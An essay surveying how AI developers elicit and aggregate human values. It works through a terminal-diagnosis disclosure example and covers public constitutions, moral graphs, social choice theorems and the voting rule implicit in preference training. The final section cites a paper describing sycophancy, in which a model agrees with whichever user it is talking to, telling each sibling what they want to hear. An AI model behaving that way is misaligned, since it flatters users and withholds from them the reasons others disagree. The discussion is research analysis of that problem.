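Surveys can establish who differs and on what, but not whose view should prevail. Suppose a developer decides to follow the majority on whether to tell patients that they will probably die. When the four groups in Blackhall and colleagues' survey are weighted equally, 54% of respondents say yes. If 70% of respondents had come from the Korean and Mexican American groups, split evenly between them, only 49% would have said yes. Someone has to choose how much weight each group gets, and the survey can't justify that choice.

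What people want disclosed also depends on whether they are the patient or a relative. *Truth-Telling to Palliative Care Patients from the Relatives' Point of View* reports on 100 people caring for patients in Türkiye. Of these, 67% did not want the patient to be told about the likely course of dying, but 71% said they would want to be informed about their own condition if they were seriously ill. When a father is ill, it may be his daughter who asks an AI assistant about it, so an assistant that learns from its users will learn mostly from relatives. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that developers should ask "for whom, and at what cost" a system is aligned, because it can serve its users well at the expense of other people it affects.

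One possible answer is to defer to each culture. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association sent it a statement written largely by Melville Herskovits. The Association argued that standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, and that respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures. It warned against a declaration that expressed only the values of Western Europe and America.

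Other anthropologists soon objected that this would leave no grounds for condemning an oppressive society. A culture also rarely has one view to defer to. An assistant that followed the Korean American majority and withheld a prognosis would go against the 35% who think the patient should know. In 1999 the association changed its position and adopted a declaration supporting human rights. The declaration defends people's right to live by their culture and to change it, as long as they don't reduce other people's capacity to do the same. That gives a developer a more workable standard. It lets families handle bad news differently but limits what they may do to one of their members, though people still have to decide where that limit lies.

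### Fair procedures

People who can't agree on an answer may still accept a procedure for reaching one. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker ran experiments on how people want others to settle their disputes. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, such as the chance to present one's own evidence. Even participants who lost generally thought a procedure fairer if it let each side make its own case. Tom Tyler later interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and found that their view of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on whether they got what they wanted.

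This is encouraging for developers, who can't give everyone the model they want but can give more people a say. Yet people may feel fairly treated even when their input has no effect. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students gave their opinion on a work target before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke first thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who had no say did. So to show that its consultation was fair, a company has to report what participants' answers changed as well as whether participants were satisfied.

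### Public input to AI principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried the idea in 2023 with *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals online. The voting software found two groups of participants with different patterns of opinion, and the organisers kept statements that had enough support in both. They then trained one model on the resulting public constitution and another on Anthropic's own.

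*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the public model's "equivalent, or even superior" performance as a step towards more democratic alignment. The result answers the worry that principles written by amateurs would ruin a model, but performance is not evidence of legitimacy. Anthropic chose to consult Americans, who are a small part of the world's users. It also decided what to do with the results, and later added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial model.

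In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contentious prompts, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. This consultation passes the test of having changed something, but again the company decided which changes to make.

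*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the public a larger role, with Denmark as its example. A deliberative body would write and regularly revise the constitution of a national AI model, marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would include a minority version with the same standing as the main text. An underdetermined one would leave the question open until someone uses the model in a particular setting. Keeping the minority versions would let outsiders see whether the same group loses every time.

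To count as contested, a disagreement must persist after informed discussion, concern values and not facts, and belong to a constituency rather than to scattered individuals. The second condition would rule out a dispute that rested only on whether bad news makes patients die faster. The third is harder to apply to the diagnosis case, because Korean Americans split 47% to 53% on telling the patient about the cancer, and the daughter and her brother come from one family. The siblings' disagreement matters as much as one between two ethnic groups, but it might not count as contested.

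Beltoft and colleagues tested their process only in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as at least 75% of the seats on the deliberative body went to those acting in good faith. The result therefore depends on choosing the right members, which is the hardest part of the problem. They accept that nobody can use the first procedure to authorise that same procedure democratically. A national project could reduce this difficulty by having an elected parliament appoint the first body, since voters could later replace the parliament. Users of a company's model can cancel their subscriptions but can't vote out its management, and someone like the father, who has never used the model, can do neither.

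## Choosing how to ask people what they value

Once a developer has decided whose values count, the result still depends on how those people are asked what they value. Each of the four main procedures for asking would record something different about the diagnosis case.

| Procedure | In the diagnosis case | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating statements | People rate "Patients have a right to know their prognosis" from 1 to 7 | How strongly they endorse a principle in general | What they would do when it conflicts with another principle |
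| Choosing between two answers | People compare advice to tell the father with advice to wait | A verdict on a particular case | Their reasons, and how hard they found the choice |
| Observing conduct | A researcher counts how many families tell | What people do when something is at stake | Why they did it, and whether they approve of it |
| Interviews or fieldwork | The daughter explains what she is afraid of, or an anthropologist spends a year with families like hers | Reasons, and what an act means to the people involved | Easy comparison between people |

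Schwartz's questionnaires use the first procedure and preference training uses the second. Economists who infer preferences from behaviour use the third.

What people say they value can be a poor guide to which answers they rate highly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated how much seven qualities of an AI's answers, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them. The same people then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. People who prioritised a quality tended to favour models that other participants had found strong on it, but they didn't favour answers that scored higher on text measures designed to match that quality. Length, formatting and refusals, which the survey didn't mention, were linked to the ratings at least as strongly as those measures.

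This may show that people don't know what sways them, or only that a program's measure of "factual" differs greatly from what a reader means by the word. Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who wrote that they wanted shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings.

Asking people to choose between answers can also miss some of what they value. Suppose the daughter thinks an assistant should give sons and daughters the same advice. A rater who sees only her conversation can't judge whether the answer is acceptable, because that depends on what the assistant would tell her brother. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable, and show that single comparisons can erase them without leaving any sign that they existed.

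### When the question shapes the answer

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people's preferences can reverse when a researcher asks for them in a different way. They later repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, using pairs of bets like this one:

- **Safe bet:** an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- **Long shot:** a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

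Both are worth 9 chips on average:

$$\frac{11 \times 12 - 1 \times 24}{12} = \frac{2 \times 79 - 10 \times 5}{12} = 9$$

Suppose a gambler chooses a safe bet over a long shot. She then says she would sell the safe bet for no less than 8 chips and the long shot for no less than 11. She has priced the long shot higher but chosen the safe bet, and no single utility function fits both. In the 1971 experiment, 127 of 173 participants set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show in 1979 that flaws in the experiments explained these reversals, but the reversals persisted.

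The usual explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people naming one concentrate on how much they could win, while people making a choice pay more attention to their chances of winning. Something similar could happen with the daughter. A question about how honest doctors should be draws attention to honesty, while a choice between two replies to her may bring her father's dread to mind.

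Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of recalling one they already had. He and his colleagues compared a good interviewer to an architect who helps people build a defensible view, rather than an archaeologist who uncovers a buried one. Everyone prefers 11 chips to 8 however the question is put, so not every preference is arbitrary. People construct preferences mainly when a choice is unfamiliar or sets one value against another, and both are true of the daughter's choice.

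People's feedback on AI answers also varies with how they are asked, though less dramatically. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings of single answers with direct comparisons between answers. People gave two answers equal ratings 40.8% of the time, but called them equal in only 30.9% of direct comparisons. When the ratings favoured one answer, the direct comparison agreed more often than not.

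People may answer a question without having a view on it. The political scientist Philip Converse found in the 1960s that many Americans' answers to the same policy questions changed almost at random from one interview to the next, and he called such answers non-attitudes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some value-laden judgments by AI raters may also be non-attitudes, while judgments about clear differences in quality are probably stable.

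Repeating questions helps distinguish a non-attitude from a change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked people in five sessions which of two patients should get a kidney, repeating six of the cases within each session and across sessions. If people contradict themselves as often within an hour as over several days, the changes are probably noise.

### Keeping only the rankings that hold

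The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offered a cautious way to use inconsistent choices in 2009. Their method, part of behavioural welfare economics, separates the options on offer from the *ancillary conditions*, such as the order of the options or the wording of the question. Let $C(X, d)$ be what a person chooses from a set of options $X$ under conditions $d$. Then $x$ ranks above $y$ only if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

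$$x \, P^* \, y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad y \notin C(X, d) \text{ for every } (X, d) \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

Suppose a researcher asks the daughter three times about her options: telling her father plainly, asking him first, or partial disclosure. She answers once for herself, once as if advising a friend, and once after reading about a patient who was angry that his family had withheld the truth from him. She favours asking him first in the first two cases and telling him plainly in the third, and never chooses partial disclosure. The researcher can conclude that she ranks partial disclosure below the other two options, but can't tell which of those two she prefers.

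This is a good rule for anyone who doesn't want to read too much into one way of asking, but it gets less informative as the researcher adds more ways, because fewer rankings survive. Bernheim and Rangel also let the researcher discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding, but somebody has to decide what counts as a misunderstanding and what counts as a mere condition. The angry patient's story might have distracted the daughter, or it might have given her a good reason to speak. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that theories of preference can't settle such questions without borrowing a view of what is good for people. They are right, but the rule is still useful when everyone agrees that a condition is irrelevant, such as the order of two answers on a screen.

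### Winks and cockfights

A developer who watches what people do, because they distrust what people say, may miss what the actions mean. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described three boys. One boy's eyelid twitches, another winks at a friend, and a third makes fun of the wink by copying it. A camera would record the same movement each time. Ryle called a report of the movement alone a *thin description*, and one that includes what the act means to the people involved a *thick description*.

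The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description the aim of his discipline, and his best-known example is the Balinese cockfight. Described thinly, it is illegal gambling on which of two birds with metal spurs will kill the other, and some men stake a large part of a year's income at even odds. Geertz found that men backed the birds of their own kin and village, and that the biggest bets were between men of high standing. He concluded that the men were staking their status, and that the money mattered because it showed how much they cared. Someone who inferred their values from the size and odds of their bets might conclude instead that they love risk.

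An interpretation like this can be wrong in ways a count of bets can't. In 1986, the anthropologist Vincent Crapanzano objected that Geertz attributed feelings to "the Balinese" without showing that any particular Balinese man had them. A thick description is therefore more convincing if the people it describes have had a chance to disagree with it.

In the diagnosis case, the father might ask whether he will be home for the summer, and his daughter might reply that he'll be in the garden by June. A thin record shows that she deceived him. But perhaps he already knows the diagnosis, and this is how they comfort each other. An assistant that treated her reply as a lie would misunderstand it.

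### The case for thick description in AI

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, applies thick description and six other anthropological concepts to AI. She questions whether researchers can infer values from behaviour and put numbers on them, whether the numbers capture what matters, and whether even a well-specified value is suitable to optimise.

One of her best examples is that repaying a gift at once turns it into a purchase, so the delay is part of what makes it a gift. A system that recorded only whether people repay each other would miss this. Her claim that optimisation assumes more is always better is less convincing, because a score can be highest at a moderate amount. For example, a reward model could rate one gentle mention of the prognosis above both silence and five reminders.

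She makes three recommendations:

- **Give affected communities authority over interpretation.** Families who shield their sick would have a say in what that practice means, instead of leaving it to engineers.
- **Protect what resists optimisation.** She argues that people destroy some goods, such as friendship, by pursuing them for a measurable benefit.
- **Extend accountability across generations.** Her model is the Haudenosaunee principle of considering a decision's effects on the next seven generations.

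She describes her conclusion as a reorientation and doesn't offer a roadmap. The first recommendation is the easiest to act on, though members of a community rarely agree on what their practices mean.

The practical objection to fieldwork is that it is slow and doesn't produce training data. Schmer-Galunder herself calls one to three years of it impractical for this purpose. Fieldwork produces notes on one community, while preference training needs thousands of labelled comparisons.

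The objection is weaker if fieldwork only has to improve the questions. *From Talk to Triage* proposes combining qualitative and quantitative research to find the values that matter in a given setting and then training a system with limited human feedback. A few months of fieldwork with families of dying patients could show a developer that many fathers already suspect the truth. Raters could then judge answers for that situation, which an engineer might not have thought to include.

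### Moral graphs

Some researchers have tried to collect richer answers from hundreds of people in minutes. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, describe a method called moral graph elicitation in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* It works as follows:

1. A participant picks a difficult question that a user might ask a chatbot. In the trial, one came from a Christian girl considering an abortion.
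2. A chatbot asks what an AI should consider in replying. If the participant gives a slogan, it asks what she pays attention to in such choices, or about someone she admires.
3. The chatbot writes a values card with a title and a list of things to attend to. It leaves out anything that is only a means to something else, and the participant edits the card until she is satisfied.
4. A language model merges duplicate cards and writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. Other participants say whether each person became wiser.
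5. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The arrows and cards form the moral graph.

In the diagnosis case, the daughter might start with "Honesty is everything" and end with a card about noticing when her father wants to know more. Her brother's card might be about protecting the hours when their father can forget that he is ill. Participants could then consider a story about someone who held the brother's value and later came to let the patient decide when to learn more.

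The trial recruited 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and politics. Half of them finished within 15 minutes. Together, the participants produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, which formed only one small circle. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking.

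These results show that people can quickly go beyond slogans and approve of the outcome, but they are weaker evidence that the arrows represent gains in wisdom. The researchers instructed the language model to make each move look like such a gain, and they acknowledge the risk that participants were approving a good story. A simple check would be to tell other participants the reverse story, in which someone moves from the supposedly wiser value to the other one. If majorities approved of both stories, the arrow would be poor evidence of which value is wiser.

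The interview may also change the values it is supposed to record. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports such an effect. Participants who said the process clarified their thinking may have discovered what they valued or built it with the chatbot's help. Slovic's architect would accept the second result, but only if the chatbot hadn't steered people towards its own design.

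### Community deliberation

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, kept human moderators and worked with far fewer people. The team, at Google DeepMind, held eight 90-minute online discussions with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The process had four stages:

1. Experts listed themes of harmful speech about each group, and the researchers used a language model to generate sample conversations on those themes.
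2. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them, and rated them again.
3. Two of the researchers turned the participants' comments into rules, and merged similar ones into a set of 38.
4. Experts checked whether the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

In one sample exchange, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that his five years in industry made him ineligible for a scholarship. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell whether he was eligible and referred him to someone who could. Ratings alone would have shown only that the reply was inappropriate.

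The resulting rules focused more on impartiality and less on harmlessness than those of AI developers. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the resulting rules, 4% of DeepMind's rules for its Sparrow chatbot, and none of Anthropic's rules for Claude or Meta's for Llama 2. Harmlessness accounted for 11% of the resulting rules and between 30% and 73% of the developers' rules.

This is probably partly because the researchers left out obviously toxic conversations, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against them. Participants also didn't write the rules or approve the final wording, so they had less authority over interpretation than Schmer-Galunder recommends.

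### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value* as a general framework for such work. They object that preferences don't separate conviction from social pressure. Plain text has a different weakness. An assistant told to "be helpful" could give a student the answers to a take-home exam or refuse to, and could defend either as helpful. A thick model adds structure by limiting what counts as a value, in one or more of four ways:

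- It must have the right form, for example by being part of living well and not just a means to something else.
- It must have a connection to real practices or moral situations.
- It must pass some basic test of fitness, as honesty does by being useful to many people in many settings.
- It must improve on another value, for example by correcting something that the other value overlooked.

Such filters could keep slogans and passing urges out of the data, but they could also remove things that people do value. The daughter's relatives expect her to carry bad news on her father's behalf, and a filter for social pressure might discard that expectation, although it is a value in Kluckhohn's sense. Edelman and colleagues criticise preference theories for relying on outside judgments about what is good, but their own filters rely on such judgments too. They make these judgments openly, however,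 so others can challenge them.

They also admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical". The most concrete product so far is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small language model from 2024 that labels parts of its answers with the considerations behind them. Its developers trained it on synthetic conversations, so it is more a test of the values card format than of interviewing people. They published no paper or evaluation results with it. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned for crowd workers to evaluate a model of this kind, but the project's final report contains no results.

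### Cost, reach, stability and recognition

| Method | Cost | People reached | Stability on repetition | Would respondents recognise the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating statements | Minutes per person | 53,472 in Schwartz and Cieciuch's study | Moderate between two of Schwartz's questionnaires | They recognise the word, but may mean different things by it |
| Choosing between answers | Often under a minute per choice | Thousands | Probably good for clear differences in quality, doubtful for hard moral cases | Not from a score alone |
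| Observing conduct | Low where records exist | Potentially millions | A family faces this diagnosis only once | Often not, since people may regret what they did |
| Chatbot interviews | 15 minutes per person | 500 | Not established | 89% felt well represented |
| Community discussions | $150 per person for two hours | 44 | Not established | Experts checked the rules, but participants didn't |
| Fieldwork | One to three years per community | Usually one community | Depends on the anthropologist | Only if the anthropologist asks them |

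STELA paid its participants a total of $6,600. At the same hourly rate, that would pay for about 350 of the 15-minute interviews. But the interviews, though cheaper, give people less time and nobody to argue with, which may matter when they have never thought about a question before.

Fieldwork takes longer, but its findings aren't necessarily more stable. Robert Redfield described the Mexican village of Tepoztlán in 1930 as a harmonious community. Oscar Lewis studied the same village in the 1940s and found it full of suspicion and conflict. The village had changed somewhat, but the two men had also asked different questions.

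Interviews are best at showing what people mean by a word. The moral graph researchers describe three different values that are all called "honesty". One is about admitting the limits of the evidence, one about avoiding misunderstanding, and one about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. People who hold any of these would get the same high score on a questionnaire.

A sensible plan would be to start with a few dozen long interviews to learn which considerations matter, then use these to write comparisons for a much larger group. Raters should be able to say that they are undecided. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, this option considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when people didn't specify whether they were torn or indifferent. The developer should repeat some questions later in a different form, and show the resulting principles to a sample of respondents. If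 the daughter's answers produced the rule "Tell patients the truth", she might reply that she only meant nobody should lie to her father if he asks.

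## Combining the values of people who disagree

People will disagree about whether the father should be told, however carefully a developer asks them. An aggregation rule is a procedure, such as an election, that turns many people's judgments into one result. Economists study these rules in social choice theory. Their results also apply to preference training, because a reward model turns many raters' judgments into one set of scores.

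### Arrow's theorem

Suppose the daughter, her brother and their aunt rank three pieces of advice: telling the father plainly (A), asking him first how much he wants to know (B), and telling him only part of the truth (C). The daughter's order is A, B, C, her brother's is B, C, A, and the aunt's is C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although each relative's own ranking is consistent.

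The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. He looked for a rule that always turns individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking, and that meets four conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of C.
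- **No dictator:** nobody's preferences prevail regardless of everyone else's.

No rule meets all four conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting meets them all when there are only two. With more options, it still avoids circular rankings if everyone has a favourite amount of disclosure and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. In other cases, a developer has to give up one of the conditions or collect information that rankings leave out, such as how much people care.

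### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi took the second route in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks gambles consistently enough to have a utility function, and that society's ranking is just as consistent. He also assumed that if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too. It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual ones:

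$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i \, u_i(x)$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights or how to compare one person's utility with another's. Suppose the daughter's utility is 1 for A and 0 for B, and her brother's is 0 for A and 1 for B. With equal weights, the totals are tied. Her numbers would represent her preferences just as well if they were all multiplied by ten, but A would then win by 10 to 1. The siblings' choices don't show which scale is right, so somebody has to judge whether losing would be worse for her or for him. Harsanyi thought people make such judgments all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes.

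Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected in 1967 that a sum leaves out fairness. If a nurse can visit only one of two equally ill patients, the expected total is the same whether she always visits the first or tosses a coin, though most people would think the coin toss fairer.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that following unanimous preferences can conflict with even a small amount of individual liberty. His example was about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but the same conflict can arise over who should hear a prognosis. In such a case, the father and an uncle are both seriously ill, and a specialist has time to give only one of them his prognosis.

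The father thinks such news does harm, but he would rather hear his own than have the uncle, his anxious brother, hear his. He ranks "nobody hears" first, "the father hears" second and "the uncle hears" last. The uncle thinks people should face facts, and that the father most needs to. He ranks "the father hears" first, "the uncle hears" second and "nobody hears" last.

Suppose each man may decide whether he hears his own prognosis when the alternative is that nobody hears one. The father would rather not hear his, so "nobody hears" ranks above "the father hears". The uncle wants to hear his, so "the uncle hears" ranks above "nobody hears". Yet both men prefer the father hearing to the uncle hearing. If we respect both their liberty and their unanimous preference, every option ranks below one of the others.

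Sen concluded that unanimous preferences shouldn't always prevail, since some of them are about other people's business. Critics replied that the two men in his example could agree to waive their rights. Either way, the paradox matters for preference training because raters mostly judge answers that affect other people, such as what someone else's father should be told. Even if every rater preferred the same answer, the father might have a right to decide for himself, and a reward model won't protect that right unless the developer or the raters take it into account.

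### The voting rule inside preference training

Many developers treat disagreement between raters as noise around a single true score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters really disagree, the usual method follows a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins.

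The proof is short. When a developer fits Bradley–Terry scores $R$ as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate against the other answers equals its actual one:

$$\text{actual win rate of } y = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(y) - R(z))}}$$

The right-hand side rises with $R(y)$, so answers with higher average win rates get higher scores. An answer's average win rate is equivalent to its Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues' (2026) review of this research, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

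The result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from the possible answers, and a separate score for each answer. Real reward models compute all their scores from one set of parameters, which can make things worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can score one answer above another that every rater prefers. This can happen because the parameters have to fit all the comparisons at once, and fitting the others better can outweigh ranking the unanimous pair correctly.

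### One hundred raters

Suppose 100 raters rank the three pieces of advice. All of them prefer asking first to partial disclosure, but sixty put telling plainly at the top and forty put it at the bottom.

| | A: tell plainly | B: ask first | C: partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the 60 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Points from the 40 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Borda total | 120 | 140 | 40 |
| Head-to-head votes won | 2 | 1 | 0 |

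Suppose raters compare three options, A, B and C. A beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40, but B has the highest Borda count. If a developer fits a reward model to all these comparisons, the best fit scores B about 0.31 higher than A. This model predicts that raters will choose B over A 58% of the time, but only 40% of them do.

The case for A is that most raters would choose it over either alternative, and removing C would not change that. B wins the Borda count only because C is on the list, which violates Arrow's independence condition. Supporters of B can reply that everyone finds it fairly acceptable, while forty people think A is the worst advice of the three. Critics of the Borda count answer that it favours bland options over ones that some people love and others hate.

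Choosing between A and B by average welfare requires comparing gains and losses across people. A gives higher average welfare if the sixty's average gain from getting A instead of B is more than two-thirds of the forty's average loss. The Borda count in effect assumes that the loss is twice the gain because the forty rank C between B and A, but that ranking gives little reason to think they care twice as much.

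Choices that seem technical can change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first reduce the raters' judgments on each pair to a single majority label. This replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks first the option that wins the most head-to-head votes, so A would win. Adding near-duplicates can also change the winner. If the list also included a paraphrase of A that everyone liked slightly less than A, A would get 220 points and B 180. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the winner may depend on which ones the developer happened to sample. The developer can give less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but then has to choose how to measure resemblance.

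Raters could also exploit the rule. If 21 of the sixty pretended to like B least, A would win by 120 points to 119.

### How far the result can fall short

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which saves most users a little reading but is a serious loss for the few who need the money.

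An example with invented numbers shows why the comparisons can't reveal this. Suppose a fifth of users are students who need the grant, and they get a utility of 1 from an answer that mentions it and 0 from one that doesn't. The other users get 0 from the first answer and 0.1 from the second. Suppose also that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by $\beta = 5$, where a higher $\beta$ means more reliable choices. The students then choose the answer that mentions the grant 99% of the time, and the others choose it 38% of the time. Each answer wins about half of the comparisons, although the first gives users 2.5 times as much utility on average (0.20 against 0.08).

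Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this kind of shortfall *distortion*. It is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case. (A policy is a model's pattern of answers.) They proved that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

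$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5, as in the grant example. For large $\beta$, pooled preference training can do about twice as badly or worse. When developers also keep the trained model close to the original, as they usually do, the worst case can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee in both settings. It looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer to any rival policy's at least half the time. With the 100 raters it would pick A, and with the three relatives it would mix all three answers equally.

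These results are worst cases, so they don't show how badly ordinary training does. The exponential result holds only when raters mostly compare answers that the original model almost never gives, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when raters compare answers the model itself produces. They also put everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, which already involves comparing utilities between people.

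Average utility may be the wrong target. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average utility as one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. One comparison per person isn't enough to pursue that goal, but Halpern and colleagues report that just one more can be enough under fairly mild conditions.

### Choosing a rule by its effects on people

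Developers could also learn each person's preferences separately and then openly choose a rule for combining them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its honesty and its gentleness. A model's *impact* lists how much its choices raise or lower each feature on average, compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these figures, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature.

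The possible impacts form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. A developer can therefore state a goal for people's welfare and use linear optimisation to find a model that meets it. The researchers study several rules:

- **Utilitarian:** maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, which they justify by Harsanyi's theorem.
- **Voting by issues:** settle each question by a vote that ignores how strongly people feel. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.
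- **Random dictatorship:** answer each question as a randomly chosen person would. This is a form of voting by issues, and a single model can reproduce its average effects or come as close as the developer likes.
- **Harm-bounded:** maximise total welfare while keeping each person's above some floor.

With the 100 raters, a random dictatorship would recommend telling plainly 60% of the time and asking first 40% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled preference training has the same average effect on welfare as answering like a random rater, provided the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. This is compatible with the Borda result, because the model they study sometimes gives lower-scoring answers. A model that always gave the top-scoring answer would choose B.

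They applied the rules to people's choices in four areas. The table shows how much total welfare a random dictatorship loses compared with the utilitarian rule. The majority margin is the average gap between the two sides' shares of the vote, so a 60 to 40 split would give 0.2.

| Data | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 0.60 | 26.0% |
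| Who should get donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 0.41 | 41.8% |

Preventing manipulation therefore involves a larger trade-off where people disagree more. In the chatbot data from 2,387 people, the utilitarian rule, pooled training and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than random answers would have. A floor on each person's welfare removed the worst harms but lowered average welfare, mostly because accommodating a few people's preferences required large sacrifices from everyone else.

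The linear assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because a developer can add features, such as one for honesty and harmony together to represent the daughter who thinks harmony is worth little if it depends on a lie. The researchers tested the assumption by adding squared features, which improved predictions on both of their measures only in the kidney data. Even there, treating people's utilities as linear reduced welfare by only about 1%. But they tested combinations of features only on the self-driving car data, where even the linear model predicted people's choices with 60% accuracy. Its log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was worse than if it had given each option a 50% chance. The 41.8% figure therefore deserves little confidence.

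The method also leaves Harsanyi's problem unsolved, because it infers the size of a person's utilities from their choices. Someone who answers consistently will tend to count for more than someone who wavers, even if the person who wavers cares more. A welfare floor protects only people whose preferences are in the data, and in the diagnosis case the data might not include the father's.

### Keeping the views apart

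A model doesn't have to merge people's views into one answer. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic.

An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The term comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public considers acceptable. The daughter would read the case for telling her father plainly, asking him first, and telling him only part of the truth. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Somebody still has to decide how large a part of the population is enough, and a careless choice can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one.

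A *steerable* model answers from a perspective that the user or developer requests. The daughter could ask for advice that follows her family's custom, and her brother could ask what a doctor who puts patients' rights first would think. Steering suits people who know which perspective they want. It is risky if the model infers the perspective from a group label, since members of a group often disagree, as the Korean Americans in Blackhall and colleagues' survey did.

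A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as some population would. If the 100 raters were that population, the model would give the same mix of advice as the random dictatorship. Researchers need this to simulate a survey, but it is odd in an advisor, because two daughters with the same problem could get different answers by chance. Sorensen and colleagues also present evidence that standard alignment training may reduce this kind of pluralism.

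For the daughter's question, the Overton approach seems the best starting point, because she is torn and may not have thought of asking her father first. All three approaches still require judgment, but about which answers, perspectives or populations to include rather than which answer should win.

### Giving way to each user

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) objects that a model can express many views across its conversations and still agree with whoever it is talking to. It might tell the daughter that honesty matters most and tell her brother that silence is kinder. Its answers would reflect both views, but neither sibling would learn why the other disagrees.

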